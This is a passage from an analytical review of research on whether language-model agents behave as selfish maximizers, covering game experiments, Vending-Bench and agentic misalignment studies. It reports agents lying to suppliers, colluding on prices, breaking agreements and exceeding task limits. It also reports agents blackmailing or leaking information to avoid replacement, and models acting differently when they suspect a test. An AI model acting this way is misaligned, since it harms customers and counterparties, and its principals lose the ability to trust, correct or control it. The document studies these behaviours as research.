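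As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though the rise was noisy. Total error fell on both, but on the hardest questions consistent mistakes fell faster than scattered ones.

The share can also rise because a model improves. On a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the pass rate. If an agent's pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, so does its "error-incoherence", even though its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. A higher share therefore does not by itself mean that a model has become more erratic, although the formula for the multiple-choice questions was different.

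Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that a badly specified training objective could still produce consistent errors, and that such errors might dominate as models become more capable.

Hägele and colleagues' experiments measure scatter in results and do not test the axioms of expected utility. Bias is measured against a correct answer, whereas a utility function may favour any answer. The traveller with circular preferences violates the axioms but makes the same foolish choice every time, so its choices have no variance. A programmer who always prefers working code to broken code has coherent preferences but may make different mistakes on different days. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that short choices grow more coherent is therefore compatible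 with Hägele and colleagues' finding that answers to their hardest questions grow more scattered.

### How far one utility function reaches

When the choices were short and their wording was fixed, most of the models tested chose coherently enough for a utility function to be a useful summary. Their choices were most reliable when one option was clearly better and least reliable when the options were close. This supports treating a model with a particular prompt as an approximately coherent agent. It is much harder to justify treating the model itself as an agent with a single utility function, because in some models even risk aversion changed with the layout of the question.

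The evidence is weakest for long tasks, where a coherent maximizer would matter most. Experimenters could test this by giving an agent an hours-long project that repeatedly requires it to trade speed against cost. They could estimate the agent's exchange rate between the two from its choices in the first half of the project, then use that rate to predict its choices in the second half. If the prediction also held after they reworded the task or rearranged the tools, that would be good evidence of a stable utility function, though that function might still come from the principal's instructions.

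## Does more reasoning, training or competition make agents more selfish?

A defender of the asocial model can accept that current language models often share with others and follow norms, but still argue that it describes what AI agents will become. On this view, today's agents behave socially because they imitate people, and the pressures that make agents more capable will gradually end that imitation.

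More reasoning, training or competition could each make agents more selfish. Reasoning before acting may lead a model to identify defection as the option with the higher payoff. Reinforcement learning on tasks may reward getting results but not treating others well. And users may copy the agents that earn the most, so that ruthless agents become more common even if no individual agent changes.

More reasoning, training or competition would make agents better at achieving their goals, but those goals need not be selfish. For example, an agent that valued the group's total payoff would cooperate more reliably if it reasoned more carefully. The forecast therefore needs evidence that these pressures make agents more selfish, as well as more effective.

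### Reasoning before a single choice

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a public goods game with three other players. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them all, and the experimenters doubled the pot. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

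In one trial, GPT-4o's last reasoning step was about maximizing self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to maximize anything. If GPT-4o had a settled preference for a higher group total, reasoning should have confirmed its decision to contribute, because every 100 points contributed added 100 to that total. Its usual generosity therefore probably did not come from such a preference.

Li and Shirado then compared models with and without reasoning in five model families. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other, who would then receive 200. In another game, the model saw one player take points from a second and could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. Each cell of the table shows the figure without reasoning first, then the figure with it.

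| | Gift in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in public goods game | Pays to punish a taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 97% → 100% |
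| Qwen3-30B | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% | 100% → 59% |

In every model family, the reasoning version was less generous in all three cooperation games, but the size of the drop varied widely. The comparisons for Claude and Qwen are the cleanest because the experimenters switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training. Reasoning barely changed Claude's choices in the two dilemmas, while Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating.

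DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 200 trials of the two dilemmas, as an asocial maximizer would. But it gave away 28% in the dictator game, about as much as people do, and it paid to punish the taker every time. A player who dislikes unfairness but expects strangers to defect could make all of these choices. Reasoning may therefore have changed some models' predictions about other players without removing their aversion to unfairness. Telling the model that the other player has already cooperated would test this.

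Li and Shirado also told the models that future interaction was uncertain, so these games test selfishness less cleanly than games described as one-shot.

### Reasoning models in groups

Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. Four copies of GPT-4o together gained 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 they would have gained by cooperating fully, while four copies of o1 gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

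However, o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o than with copies of itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado report that o1 also cooperated more when it started with more points. They conclude that reasoning models do not defect unconditionally.

Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the players a way to enforce cooperation. At the start of each round, each model joined one of two institutions and then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6. One institution had no penalties. In the other, members could spend a token to take three from a low contributor or give one to a high contributor.

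Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed about 18.7 tokens a round and joined the institution with sanctions up to 99% of the time. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4 tokens a round and joined that institution 28% of the time. Other reasoning models stuck to a fixed contribution or swung between cooperating and defecting.

The two models' explanations differ less than their contributions do. One o1-mini agent wrote that free-riding would maximize its personal gain. Llama wrote that contributing fully would raise the project's earnings, and therefore Llama's own payoff, and might lead others to reward it. A selfish player who expected rewards could give the same explanation. A player earns more by free-riding in a single round without sanctions, but a group of free riders ends up with less than a group that uses sanctions effectively.

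### When reasoning supports cooperation

Newer reasoning models do not defect automatically. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a harmony game, in which cooperating is each player's best move whatever the other does. All three cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not fully understand the game. In the main game, the reasoning models responded mostly to their partner's strategy and differed in how they played the last round. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote out reasons and still often cooperated in the last round.

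*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer games, in which copies of a model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt asked the models to aim for long-term rewards and gave a 99% chance of another round after each one. When another round is that likely, even a selfish player has a strong reason to cooperate.

When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned before every move and saw the last 80 rounds, it always cooperated in three of the four games. In the fourth, a trust game, it cooperated only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% when it answered without reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that models often dwelt on past defections in their written reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. When the researchers replaced most of the visible history in the trust game with invented records of cooperation, the models they tested cooperated much more.

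They then trained Mistral 7B on explanations that looked ahead to the long-term results of each choice. Its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of the training. Nearly all the training explanations ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. Still, the effect of reasoning depends on what the model reasons about. In games like these, reasoning that leads to defection often makes a model worse at maximizing even its own points.

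### A selfish goal or a puzzle?

Reasoning could lower cooperation by helping a model pursue a selfish goal it already had. Alternatively, the model may treat a prompt full of points and options as an exam question whose right answer is the equilibrium. Li and Shirado suggest a related explanation, that models may learn to approach any problem as a contest because many of the benchmarks used to train and test reasoning resemble contests.

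*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives some support to this suggestion. Agents with a cooperative objective could help each other without losing anything, yet some withheld help. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although the environment had no market. Withholding help gained these agents nothing by itself, so they seem to have treated a cooperative task as a competitive one.

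An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing which answer counts as correct. The experimenter would first ask a model that stops cooperating when it reasons, such as Qwen3-30B, which option earns it more points. After the model answers, the experimenter would say that the exercise is over and ask it to make a real division, in which the points are computing time that it and another agent both need for their tasks. The model should now share more if it had defected to solve the puzzle, but keep the computing time if it has a selfish goal.

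It would also help to run the same test with a prompt that defines success as the group's total. A puzzle-solver should then cooperate. A selfish agent might cooperate too, but only where someone could notice a defection.

Experimenters should judge a model by its choices as well as its written reasoning. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that GLM 5.3 treated one counterparty differently without clearly stating the relevant reason in its text. Models also sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being tested, and this suspicion could change how they behaved.

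### Social behaviour before and after training

Comparing reasoning models with other models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in other ways. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, came closer by testing successive versions of small open-weight models from seven families. They compared each pretrained model with a version trained to imitate example answers and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds.

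When the models could see the last 40 rounds of a public goods game, the pretrained versions contributed about 58% of the time, the versions trained on examples about 38%, and the final versions, after reinforcement learning, about 37%. Nearly all of the average drop came from training on examples, before any reinforcement learning. This is evidence against rewards for results being the main cause.

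The high initial rate of cooperation may also be misleading. The pretrained SmolLM2 cooperated more than 99% of the time in several games, whatever the payoffs, but in the traveller's dilemma it nearly always made the least cooperative choice. It may have been picking the option in the same position each time. On average, the trained versions responded more to the payoffs, so part of the fall in cooperation may come from models starting to base their choices on the game.

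The DeepSeekMath family fits the pessimistic forecast much better. It contributed about 99% of the time after pretraining, 36% after training on examples and 4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the traveller's dilemma, players each claim a sum and the lowest claimant gets a bonus, so selfish players undercut one another down to the minimum. But DeepSeekMath's claims in that game hardly changed with reinforcement learning, staying at about 69 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on mathematics made it less generous in one game but did not make it a consistent maximizer.

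Another family, Nemotron-Cascade, went through a longer series of training stages. The table shows its average cooperation in five games after each stage.

| Latest training stage | One-shot choice | 200 rounds, last 40 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 55% | 46% |
| Imitating examples | 40% | 45% |
| Human preferences | 56% | 39% |
| Following instructions | 67% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 54% |
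| Writing code | 61% | 53% |
| Repairing software | 62% | 52% |

The three stages of training on mathematics and software lowered cooperation by about five percentage points in one-shot choices and one point in repeated games. Training on human preferences had larger effects, raising cooperation in one-shot choices and lowering it in repeated games.

Liu and colleagues also showed the models the same past records and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would very likely follow. In the public goods game, averaged over all families and versions, the models contributed about 74% of the time when told it was the last round and 73% when told play would probably continue. An asocial maximizer would contribute nothing in the last round.

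These models have at most eight billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning was probably light compared with that of current leading models. The results are evidence against the claim that any training on checkable tasks makes a model selfish. They do not show the effects of much heavier training of this kind, which is what worries Byrnes.

### Competition between strategies

Competition could make agents more selfish without changing any model, if people keep the selfish agents and drop the others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using strategies that models wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in each of several prompt styles, first in words and then as programs.

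Each simulation had 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. They all played 1,000 rounds against each other, drawing a strategy at random from those with their attitude. The simulation then replaced a random player with a copy of another, and players with higher scores were more likely to be copied. This continued until every player had the same attitude.

When the population started with four players of each attitude, aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude, using the basic prompt. Without selection, they would have taken over in a third. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies beat its cooperative ones when they met, scoring 2.09 points a round to 1.55. But cooperative strategies scored 3.00 each when they played each other, compared with 1.81 for aggressive ones. In the balanced population, an aggressive player therefore averaged about 2.1 points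 a round and a cooperative one about 2.5.

The outcome depends on the starting mix of attitudes. If eight of the 12 players are aggressive, these figures imply that both attitudes earn about 1.94 on average. Aggression should then take over about as often as its initial share of two-thirds, and it did so in 66% of runs. With Claude's strategies and the same starting mix, aggression took over in only 36% of runs, because Claude's aggressive strategies set off more mutual defection and earned less.

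Asking the models to criticize and revise their strategies made their aggressive strategies more profitable. After revision, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 2.57 points a round against its cooperative ones, mainly because the aggressive strategies had become more cooperative. When each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, aggressive strategies took over more often in most cases, perhaps because other players found it harder to tell exploitation from accidents.

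Claude 3.5 Sonnet also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academic researchers sharing findings, but it complied when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering. A model that applies different norms to science and business would behave this way, but an asocial maximizer would have no reason to treat the two settings differently.

### Larger and more anonymous groups

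Selfish agents did much better in the follow-up, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for users who wanted either a selfish agent or one that served the group. The strategies played three games for 20 rounds: a public goods game, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game about harvesting a shared resource. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

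In each simulation, 512 users started with different combinations of model and attitude, and tended to copy the combinations of users who earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on group size. In the table, 0% is the lowest possible total for group earnings and 100% is the highest.

| | Groups of 4: users with group-minded agents | Groups of 4: group earnings | Groups of 64: users with group-minded agents | Groups of 64: group earnings |
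|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four, but only one thirty-second in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance. If half of all users have such agents, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only them, and the high earnings of these groups attract imitators. A random group of 64 will almost never contain only group-minded agents.

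The models' selfish strategies also differed. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated much more than the other models' until the last round, so groups made up entirely of them still earned well. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies earned close to the minimum. Yet in groups of 64, those GPT strategies ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the disaster game, so selection favoured the model whose selfish strategies did the most damage to their groups.

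Willis and colleagues present these results as a warning about risks, not a forecast. Their users cared only about payoffs, and their agents could not communicate, build reputations or choose partners, any of which might help cooperation survive. The result doesn't require any language model to have selfish motives. If users ask for selfish agents and others copy them, the asocial model could predict a population's behaviour well even though the same language models would behave differently under other instructions.

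### How far the trend extends

In this evidence, optimization pressure sometimes increases cooperation and sometimes reduces it. It favoured cooperation between pairs that could retaliate and defection in large anonymous groups. Training on mathematics sharply cut contributions in one family of models but barely affected cooperation in another. Over successive generations, some companies' small models have become less cooperative and others' have become more so. Anyone forecasting whether agents will become more selfish therefore has to specify what the particular kind of training or competition rewards.

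Defenders of the asocial model can still reasonably reply that pressure could produce agents that cooperate only while it benefits them, much as Gemini 3 Pro cooperated only until the last round. Evidence that capable models cooperate in repeated games does not rule this out.

The clearest results on reasoning come from models released around early 2025, and the best results on training come from small models. They suggest that reasoning will continue to make some models defect in games that look like textbook problems, but they are weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would behave after much heavier training. Developers could provide better evidence by testing a leading model at several points during training, in games with an announced last round or an anonymous gift.

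## How do agents behave when given a goal, tools and other parties to deal with?

In longer tasks, language-model agents sometimes lie to suppliers, fix prices with rivals and break deals they have made, much as an asocial maximizer would. This is some of the best evidence for the asocial model. But in most of these tasks someone had told the agent to make money, so it may have harmed others to enrich its principal without wanting anything for itself.

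### Whose interest is the agent pursuing?

Suppose a company tells an agent to rent an office as cheaply as possible. The agent hides the company's budget from the landlord and invents a cheaper offer from another building. It may just be doing what the company asked, or it may want to keep running and expect the company to replace an agent that overpays. The landlord would see the same behaviour in both cases.

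An experimenter could distinguish an obedient agent from a self-interested one by making the agent's interest conflict with the company's. The landlord might offer the agent a month of computing time for its own use in return for accepting a higher rent, in a deal the company would not notice. An obedient agent would refuse, and a self-interested one would accept if it valued the computing time. To check whether the agent values the time, the experimenter could first offer it when accepting would harm nobody.

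Changing the company's goal would be a simpler but weaker test. If the company asks for a deal that is fair to both sides, an obedient agent should stop bluffing, but a self-interested one might also stop to keep its role.

Neither agent gives the landlord's welfare any weight, so the asocial model predicts how both will negotiate. The difference matters more to the company than to the landlord, because only the obedient agent can be relied on to stop when the company tells it to. Some language models do seem to be selfish only on someone else's behalf. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half of its own points but advised a client to give almost nothing.

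### Pricing agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods, each with instructions to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The prompt did not mention collusion, but the agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, at the customers' expense. Small changes in the prompt changed how high prices went, and the agents' notes suggested that they avoided cutting prices partly to prevent a price war.

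Two asocial maximizers could do the same, just as they can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. Customers are not players in the pricing game, so the agents can cooperate with each other while giving customers no weight. The profits went to the firms, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4 wanted anything for itself.

### Running a simulated shop

*Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can run a business for a simulated year. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in commerce, gives the model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Andon Labs scores the model on its final bank balance and prompts it to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

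The table shows average balances from the single-player version and the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers both versions.

| | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
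| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

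A maximizer that gave honesty no weight would lie whenever it expected to gain by it. GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so the most profitable agent was not the most deceptive. Its record does not prove that it valued honesty for its own sake, because it may have judged that honest dealing was more profitable.

The cartels fit the asocial model more closely. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle for less than $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. If customers always buy the cheapest bottle, a seller with a third of the market can triple its sales by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then asked the organizers to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

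Over the six Arena games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. The models could complain to the organizers, who never intervened, so cheating carried no outside penalty. Opus 5 also planned to install a second machine, although its task allowed only one. An obedient agent would have respected that limit, but Opus 5 may have put more weight on the instruction to maximize profit.

Successive Claude models show no steady trend in collusion or deception. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Claude Opus 4.6 sending competitors to expensive suppliers and denying it months later. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports a return to deceptive negotiation by Claude Fable 5, which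 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 then colluded in every Arena game, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

Vending-Bench cannot show whether a model is pursuing its own interest or one it was assigned, because the prompt calls the bank account the model's own and tells the model to fill it. A model that lies to a supplier may want the money, or it may be following an instruction to act as if it did. Opus 5.5's refusals to collude show that the instruction does not override everything else. An experimenter could learn more by having the model run the same vending machine for a charity that wants to sell cheap food and break even.

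### Running a real shop

Models running real shops have made the opposite mistake. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Its prompt, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes in *Project Vend*, described it as the owner of a vending machine with the task of generating profits. The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claude let staff talk it into discounts, gave some goods away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

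In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, a second agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

The model seems to have kept acting as a helpful assistant to whoever was talking to it, even when this hurt the business it was supposed to serve. A selfish agent would not run a shop this way, and neither would a competent servant of a selfish owner. Yet newer models in the simulation often refuse refunds that customers are owed. The difference may be because developers have changed the models, or because simulated customers push less hard than real ones. Testing one model with the same prompt on both simulated and real customers would help separate these explanations.

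Agents also still struggle in real markets. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent and run real businesses. In early December 2026, its page showed a same-day funeral programme service with two sales and a $503 loss, and a Santa-themed site with four sales and a $177 loss. Modelling an agent's goals is not enough to predict its results if the agent is bad at achieving those goals.

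Losing money may itself change how an agent behaves. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, often for the worse. The agents' values need not have changed, because a business close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a risky or illegal deal. An asocial maximizer might therefore also turn to crime only when its business was failing.

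### Cheating on request

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When people could instead delegate the reports to a machine, they chose a goal for it between accuracy and profit, and choosing profit let them benefit from a lie without stating it. Only 12% to 16% stayed honest in this case.

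In further experiments, people wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time.

The models gained nothing by cheating, so their cheating looks like obedience rather than greed. The most effective safeguard, an explicit ban on this specific kind of cheating in the user's instructions, supports that reading. A model pursuing the higher payment for itself would have had less reason to obey the ban. These models are old, and Opus 5.5's refusals to collude suggest that some newer ones are more selective about what they will do for a principal.

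### Sharing a resource

Shared resources test whether agents will hold back for the sake of a group, or for their own future. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the agents can safely catch 50 tonnes a month between them. Only the strongest of the 15 models tested could sustain the fish stock, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which is broadly consistent with the Kantian model.

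The collapses in GovSim are weak evidence of selfishness. If the others hold back, a selfish agent that plans ahead should hold back too, because it wants fish next month. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) attributes most of GovSim's failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

Borah then gave one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for a round is:

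payoff = amount taken ÷ 3 + amount left in the pool ÷ 4

In the equal-power version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the other versions, one agent chooses after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take up to $30, or a "king", who can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it. The table shows how often the pool survived all 12 rounds in five runs of each version.

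| | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unequal power clearly caused harm, but most of the kings were poor maximizers. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. Doing this for 11 rounds and taking everything in the twelfth earns 11 × 20 + 25 = 245 points.

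The kings played by GPT-4o mini took 96% of what was left, and every run ended almost at once. Yet GPT-4o mini could apparently identify the better strategy. In a separate test, all six models usually chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab when asked which would yield more.

GPT-4o, which Borah considers the most cooperative of the six, came closer to the asocial maximizer's best play. In the runs Borah shows from GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. With $75 left in the last round, a king who takes everything gains 6.25 points and deprives the other three of 56.25 in total, so a king who cared much about the others would not do it. Borah also finds GPT-4o's kings the most similar to human kings, but the people played only one round, so they had no future harvests to protect.

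When kings could lie, they misstated the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, and GPT-4o's kings did so in all 40 of theirs. They usually understated it, which led the others to take less. That leaves more for the king, but the kings could also have been trying to protect the pool. If so, they failed, because GPT-4o's groups survived less often when the king could lie.

Agents can also differ when their instructions leave open how to weigh their own interests against the group's. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, had 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 residents each. An agent's utility is highest in a half-full neighbourhood and falls more slowly above half full than below it. An agent that leaves a neighbourhood of 20 for one of 29 raises its own utility from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers everyone else's combined utility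 by 1.34.

Li and colleagues told agents to consider both their own utility and the group's, without saying how to weigh them. o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default, but became more altruistic when agents could post on a message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group even when this lowered their own utility. Since the instructions were the same, obedience alone cannot explain the difference.

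### Managers, promises and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a workplace hierarchy to a public goods game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and each token contributed returns 0.32 tokens to every member. Each agent is instructed in its prompt to maximize its own total earnings. In any one round, an agent earns 13.6 tokens more by keeping all its tokens than by contributing them all.

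Most of the models contributed anyway. With no manager and no communication, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and groups of GPT-4o gave about 10 tokens a round per agent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 12. Grok 3 gave 1.5 and Qwen Plus gave nothing. When agents could send messages, Qwen often promised to contribute, and it broke 13% of its explicit promises. Several models were therefore fairly generous under the same kind of instruction that preceded cartels in Vending-Bench, although contributing can also benefit the contributor in a repeated game if others respond.

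Seyedin and colleagues conclude that Grok cooperates once a manager can punish it. They base this on a rise from 16% to 100% in the share of rounds in which Grok contributed anything. A manager can take up to 30 tokens from a worker, more than free-riding saves, so a selfish agent that expected punishment would contribute too. But the groups with managers could also talk, and the groups without managers in this comparison could not. In another experiment, communication alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%. Most of the change may therefore come from talking, which doesn't alter payoffs, rather than the threat of punishment.

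Paying the manager 5 tokens a round had a clearer effect. Agents elected the manager every five rounds and could privately offer each other deals for votes. Only Claude and Qwen offered such deals when the manager was unpaid, but Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also did when the manager received a salary. GPT-4o never did. Agents and managers kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace.

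These agents had been told to maximize their earnings and were trying to win a paid job, so they may again have made the deals because they were following instructions. Small differences in the study may also be unreliable, because Gemini contributed in 96% of rounds in one experiment and 55.5% in another, both with neither a manager nor communication.

### When the agent itself is threatened

In the cases so far, the agents mostly harmed outsiders or rivals. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether agents would act against the organisation they worked for. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers a business goal and access to email at fictional companies. In some versions, the agent learned that the company planned to replace it, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the agent's goal.

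Models from every developer sometimes harmed the people involved, for example by blackmailing them or leaking confidential information. Either kind of threat alone could lead to this behavior. Instructions against it made it less common but did not stop it.

The cases in which an agent harms its principal to avoid replacement are the best evidence here for something like self-interest, because the agent is not obeying that principal. The versions about a change of direction are harder to classify, because the agent defended a goal the company had given it earlier against what the company now wanted. This is close to the goal protection that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

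But the researchers built the scenarios so that harmful action was one of the few ways to avoid the threat, and they knew of no such case in real use. The results show what models can do under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do it in practice.

### Goals, roles and suspected tests

These results have at least three possible explanations. The agents may have been pursuing goals and choosing actions that served those goals. They may have been playing a role that the prompt suggested. Or they may have suspected a test and acted differently than they would have with real stakes.

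Opus 5.5's invented price list looks like goal pursuit, because the model worked out which figures would help it bargain. Goal pursuit could also explain a result in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports a test of whether models exceed their permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If Sol was pursuing its task too single-mindedly, the result for Astra, the stronger model, suggests that developers can reduce this without making a model less capable. But a model could also behave perfectly in the test because it recognised it.

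Role-play explains some behaviour that maximization does not. An instruction to do whatever it takes resembles the opening of a story about a ruthless tycoon, and an AI that learns it will be replaced is a familiar character in fiction. The agent may be continuing the story by doing what such a character would do, as in the persona selection model.

Borah tested one version of this idea by renaming the king "Agent D" and a peasant "Agent A". GPT-4o mini still emptied the pool and GPT-4o still preserved it, so the kings were probably not imitating royalty in literature. They could still have been playing another part, such as a contestant in a game. Role-play would not make the conduct harmless, since a real supplier would lose the same money if the agent lied while playing a role.

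Evidence on how suspecting a test affects agents' behavior is mixed. In the study of threatened agents, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was a test. Andon Labs' researchers accept that the models in Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

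Suspicion also affected how Claude Fable 5.2 traded. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went out of business, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Its caution was partly justified, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and ones that close. But a model may trade quite differently when it believes its customers exist, so this result is a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

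## When is it sensible to assume selfish agents anyway?

It can be sensible to assume that agents are selfish, even if most of them are not, when the assumption correctly predicts the behaviour that matters or when overlooking a selfish agent would do more harm than distrusting a generous one. Economists and philosophers have defended the assumption on both grounds.

### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

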